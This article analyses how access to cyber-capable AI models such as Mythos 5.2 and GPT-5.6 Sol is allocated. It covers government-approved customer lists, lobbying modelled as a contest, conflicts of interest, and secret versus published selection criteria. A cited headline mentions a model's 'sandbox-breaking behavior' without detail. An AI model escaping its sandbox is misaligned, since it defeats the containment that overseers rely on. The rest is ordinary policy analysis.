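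Direct access widened more slowly. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to a small set of vetted organisations, then let others apply through its Cyber Verification Program. In November, it released Mythos 5.2, which organisations can request through that programme or a similar one for life sciences. Claude Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can use the model through Claude Security (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

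Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Reading ten million tokens of code once therefore costs $80. A thorough search would cost much more because the model reads the same code repeatedly and writes long reports. Still, most organisations that want direct access probably find it harder to pass the vetting than to pay for the tokens.

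### The customers approved for GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day the government restored partners' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would at first go only to customers approved by the Trump administration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that there were roughly 20 such customers and that OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross its own risk threshold. The company agreed to the limit but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". It later released Sol to the public.

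OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted extensive safety testing but wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*. A government can test a model and decide it is safe enough for a certain kind of user without choosing the users by name.

A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the official told CNBC that cooperation is voluntary and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. This may be formally true, since the executive order Trump signed in June described companies' participation as voluntary. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government forced its main competitor to shut down two models, which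 made refusing riskier.

The selection continued as a "trusted partner" programme, whose members get advanced models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. CNBC reported that under a new mechanism, Anthropic and OpenAI might need government approval for their choice of early partners.

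In August the government finalized a voluntary framework for testing new models, but it had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers control access. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said the country still lacked a "statutory, predictable process", according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

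### Lobbying for a place

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Economists model this kind of competition as a contest in which everyone spends money but only the winner gets the prize.

Suppose four equal firms want one place that is worth 1 to each of them, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all lobbying. If the others spend X in total, a firm that spends x can expect to gain

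x/(x + X) − x.

If a firm spends x and its rivals spend X in total, its chance of winning rises with its spending at a rate of X/(x + X)², so it should spend more until this rate falls to 1. If all four firms reason the same way, X is 3x and the rate is 3/(16x), which equals 1 when each firm spends 3/16. Together they spend 0.75 to compete for a prize of 1, and each has a 25% chance of winning and an expected gain of 1/16. A free lottery would give them the same chances and leave each with an expected gain of 1/4.

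With n equal firms, total spending is (n − 1)/n, so ten firms would together spend 0.9. An auction can also take most of the winner's gain, but the seller receives the money, whereas lobbying uses up executives' and consultants' time.

When firms value access differently, the contest favours those with the most to gain privately. If access is worth 4 to a large company and 1 to a small one, the large company spends 0.64, the small one spends 0.16, and the large one wins 80% of the time. The small firm might protect more people, but in this model that doesn't raise its chance of winning.

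Some lobbying is useful. A water company that explains which of its systems depend on old software gives Anthropic information it needs. Firms spend less if the decision maker responds less to spending. If quadrupling a firm's spending only doubled its odds against each rival, the four firms would spend 0.375 in total. If everyone who met a fixed standard got access, one applicant's success would no longer reduce another's chances. Firms would then spend money on meeting the standard, which is useful if the standard requires better security.

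### Company or government selection

A government has some advantages in choosing users. Its intelligence agencies may know that a respectable-looking company works for a foreign service, and it can warn one laboratory about an applicant that another has rejected. It can also give weight to the likely victims of an attack, who take no part in the sale. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is transparent, fair, and based on law and technical facts.

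But the government was also a customer, so officials were allocating capacity that their own agencies wanted. They opposed new partners partly because these might slow the government's use of Mythos. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Kahn (2026) observes in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* that Amodei had not done what technology executives usually do to win the administration's favour.

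None of this proves favouritism. The administration restricted OpenAI too, and it approved more organisations for Mythos 5 than for Sol. OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, but Anthropic had already released its models, so it was too late to ask it to hold them back. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing companies with "No law. No process. No oversight." Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the choices were careful or political.

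Companies can also have conflicts of interest when they choose who gets access. Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are also among its largest backers. Including them made sense because much of the world's software runs on their products, but a competitor of theirs that Anthropic left out would have had no independent body to appeal to.

### Published criteria and secret ones

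One argument for keeping criteria secret is that attackers will imitate whatever they know reviewers want. Suppose 100 honest applicants and 10 malicious ones apply. If the criteria are secret, 60 honest applicants and one malicious one get access, because the other 40 honest applicants don't know what evidence to send. If the criteria are published, 90 honest applicants and two malicious ones get access. Publishing therefore admits 30 more defenders and one more attacker. This is worthwhile if the extra attacker does less harm than the 30 extra defenders do good, which may be true for a tool that explains known flaws but probably not for one that can attack a power grid.

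Publishing the selection criteria does less harm if the evidence they require is hard to fake, such as a long record of maintaining widely used software. A claim that an attack would affect 100 million people is easier to inflate, because a company can count its customers' customers.

Secret rules also work badly when some applicants know them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the White House's testing framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. If a list of approved customers worked the same way, it would favour applicants with contacts in Washington, and a foreign intelligence service would have a better chance of learning the rules than a volunteer who maintains free software.

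The government could publish what an applicant must prove and keep secret how it detects false claims, much as tax authorities publish the tax rules but not what triggers an audit. It would have a better reason to withhold the names of approved organisations, since thieves could use a full list to choose whose accounts to steal. It could still publish how many large and small organisations in each industry applied and were approved, and let an independent inspector see the names.
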